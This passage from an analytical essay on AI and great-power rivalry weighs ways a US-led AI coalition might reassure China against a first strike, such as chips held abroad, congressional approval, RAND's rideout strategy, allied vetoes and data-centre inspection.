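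Limits on weapons might be easier to trust than limits on AI. One idea is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Its sensors would have to detect an attack, and both sides would have reasons to try to fool them. A missile that switches itself off when it enters Chinese airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to track its own location. But neither weapon would reassure China much if the United States kept enough weapons without such limits.

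Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as cutting power to military data centres after an American first strike. They compare these penalties to the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result, so states can still dispute whether an automatic penalty applies.

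Some smaller steps to reassure rivals are possible now. The Pentagon could let more members of Congress see its most secret weapons programmes, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. AI developers could include respect for sovereignty in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-designed weapons might instead alarm Beijing by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

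### Two measures against a rival's doubts

**Chips held abroad.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips would serve as a deposit that could stay in place indefinitely, and the host would not need to judge American intentions until it saw an attack. The arrangement therefore guards fairly well against the danger that a new president might be more aggressive.

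A deposit of compute abroad works less well when the imbalance of power is growing. If the United States put 30 percent of its compute abroad and its total then grew 3.3-fold in a year, the recent rate of growth worldwide, the same chips would make up only 9 percent. The deposit would have to grow with the total. An attacker with far superior AI might also seize the chips while striking China, although it would then have to win in two places at once.

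China would have to trust the host as well. It might doubt that Japan would destroy American chips to punish an attack on China. The United States, meanwhile, would not want to leave the chips in a country that might hand them over. A neutral country with good security might suit both governments, but both would put heavy pressure on it in a crisis.

**Approval by Congress.** Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike or, more ambitiously, to get its approval. Suppose China sees a 20 percent chance that a future president would want to attack and a 40 percent chance that Congress would agree. A binding approval rule would then lower the chance of an attack, as China sees it, from 20 to 8 percent, which is below the 10 percent threshold in the example. But if the same election produced both the aggressive president and an obedient Congress,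 the chance would stay close to 20 percent.

The wording of such a law would matter a great deal. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Presidents have also argued that particular operations did not need approval, such as the air strikes on Libya in 2011 and on Iran in 2025. They can also keep most of Congress uninformed about covert action for long periods. A Chinese analyst who knew this history would give the law some weight, but perhaps not enough to bring the danger down to 8 percent.

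### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would require much less trust from China. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, but it would not try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI and to keep as many options as possible open afterwards.

Restraint lowers China's estimate of the danger of waiting, while resilience lowers the chance that an attack would work. In the example above, China attacked because it put the danger at 15 percent, above the 10 percent threshold that applies when an attack is certain to work. If spare data centres and better defences cut the chance of success to 50 percent, the threshold doubles to 20 percent and China waits, even though it has learned nothing new about American intentions.

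Rideout has its own security dilemma. Systems that could defeat China's AI-enabled forces might also weaken China's ability to retaliate. Gorbachev had the same fear about missile defence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, addresses this more directly. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI development, and he wants the United States to use new AI capabilities sparingly, to show that it does not intend to subjugate anyone. He also wants an equivalent of the assured retaliation that kept the nuclear peace, so that no attacker could expect a strike to go unpunished.

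Both RAND proposals would suit a coalition seeking an ordinary military edge. They are hard to combine with a decisive advantage over every rival, because China would feel safe only if it too could survive the race, and a decisive advantage would make that impossible.

### Whether allies make restraint more believable

Patell and Guest write about the United States alone and leave open how restraint would work among several countries. A coalition could reduce the risk that peaceful intentions later change. An American election might produce both an aggressive president and an obedient Congress, but it would not change the governments of Germany and Japan. If several members had to approve a first strike, more people in more countries would have to change their minds before one could happen. Allied parliaments, courts and newspapers would also give China more chances to learn what the coalition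 was planning.

Allies have sometimes urged restraint. On 30 November 1950, after Chinese troops had driven back UN forces in Korea, Harry Truman told reporters that the United States had always actively considered using the atomic bomb. Clement Attlee flew to Washington within days. Truman said he hoped never to use the bomb and wanted to keep Britain informed, but he would not give Britain a veto. Attlee could not insist on one because his government depended on American protection.

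Allies in an AI coalition would be similarly dependent, and their influence would shrink as the leader's power grew. In the earlier example of an ally that makes essential equipment, its help was worth 50 to the leader at first but only 4 once the leader was ahead. If the leader stood to gain 50 from dominating China, the ally's threat to withdraw that help could restrain it while it was still building its lead, but not afterward. Arrangements that bind the leader to its allies for longer, such as allied custody of models, could therefore reassure China as well, if the allies were willing to use their power on China's behalf.

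It is uncertain whether allies would be willing to block an attack by the leader. Some would share the benefits of victory, and those with territorial disputes with China might want the leader to press harder. Distant members with a lot of trade to lose are the most likely to object, but they may have little that the leader needs. A Dutch veto would probably reassure China more than a Japanese one.

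Rivals can also judge the coalition's leader by how it treats its allies. When Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it showed how quickly one department could change the terms of access. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the United States would be more careful with an enemy than it had been with Britain.

### Measures that reach several audiences

Allies and rivals can watch the same measure and draw different conclusions from it. The table compares the likely effects of four measures.

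| Measure | Allies' fears | Rivals' fears | The lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control of the best models | Less fear of abandonment, and of entrapment if allies can block an attack | Lower if an ally would stop a first strike, higher if more hostile states gain the models | More exposed to theft |
| Slower training | Less fear of entrapment, but more fear that China will catch up | Lower if China can confirm the slowdown | Shorter, unless China slows down too |
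| Open membership | More fear of leaks and lost privileges | Lower if Beijing could meet the conditions | Shorter if new members receive chips or models |
| Inspection | Lower for members allowed to inspect, higher for host countries | Lower if inspectors find nothing alarming | At risk if inspectors learn technical secrets |

Shared control benefits allies the most but makes theft more likely. If each holder has an independent 5 percent chance a year of having the model stolen, five holders together face about a 23 percent chance of at least one theft a year. The leader would see that as a reason to keep the model to itself. China might find shared control reassuring because it could hope to steal a copy.

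Slower AI training divides the allies. A six-month pause would use up most of the present seven-month lead in models, which might please Portugal and alarm Taiwan. The pause would reassure China only if China could verify it. Anthropic's announcement of a six-week delay, for example, gave outsiders no way to tell what the company was training in the meantime. If the United States and China paused together, the gap between them would stay about the same, so Taiwan would have less to fear than if the United States paused alone.

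How much open membership would reassure a rival depends on the conditions for joining. China is unlikely to give up AI-powered repression to join. It could more easily meet a condition about its conduct abroad, such as accepting the same limits on first strikes as other members, but many of the coalition's supporters would refuse to share chips with a government that still practised such repression. The coalition could instead offer China a separate agreement on first strikes.

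Inspection has the best precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side had to show the other how it made missiles. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips going in without seeing any models, though they would not learn what the chips were for. If they were allowed to find out, they would also learn which data centre mattered most, which would be useful to a government planning an attack.
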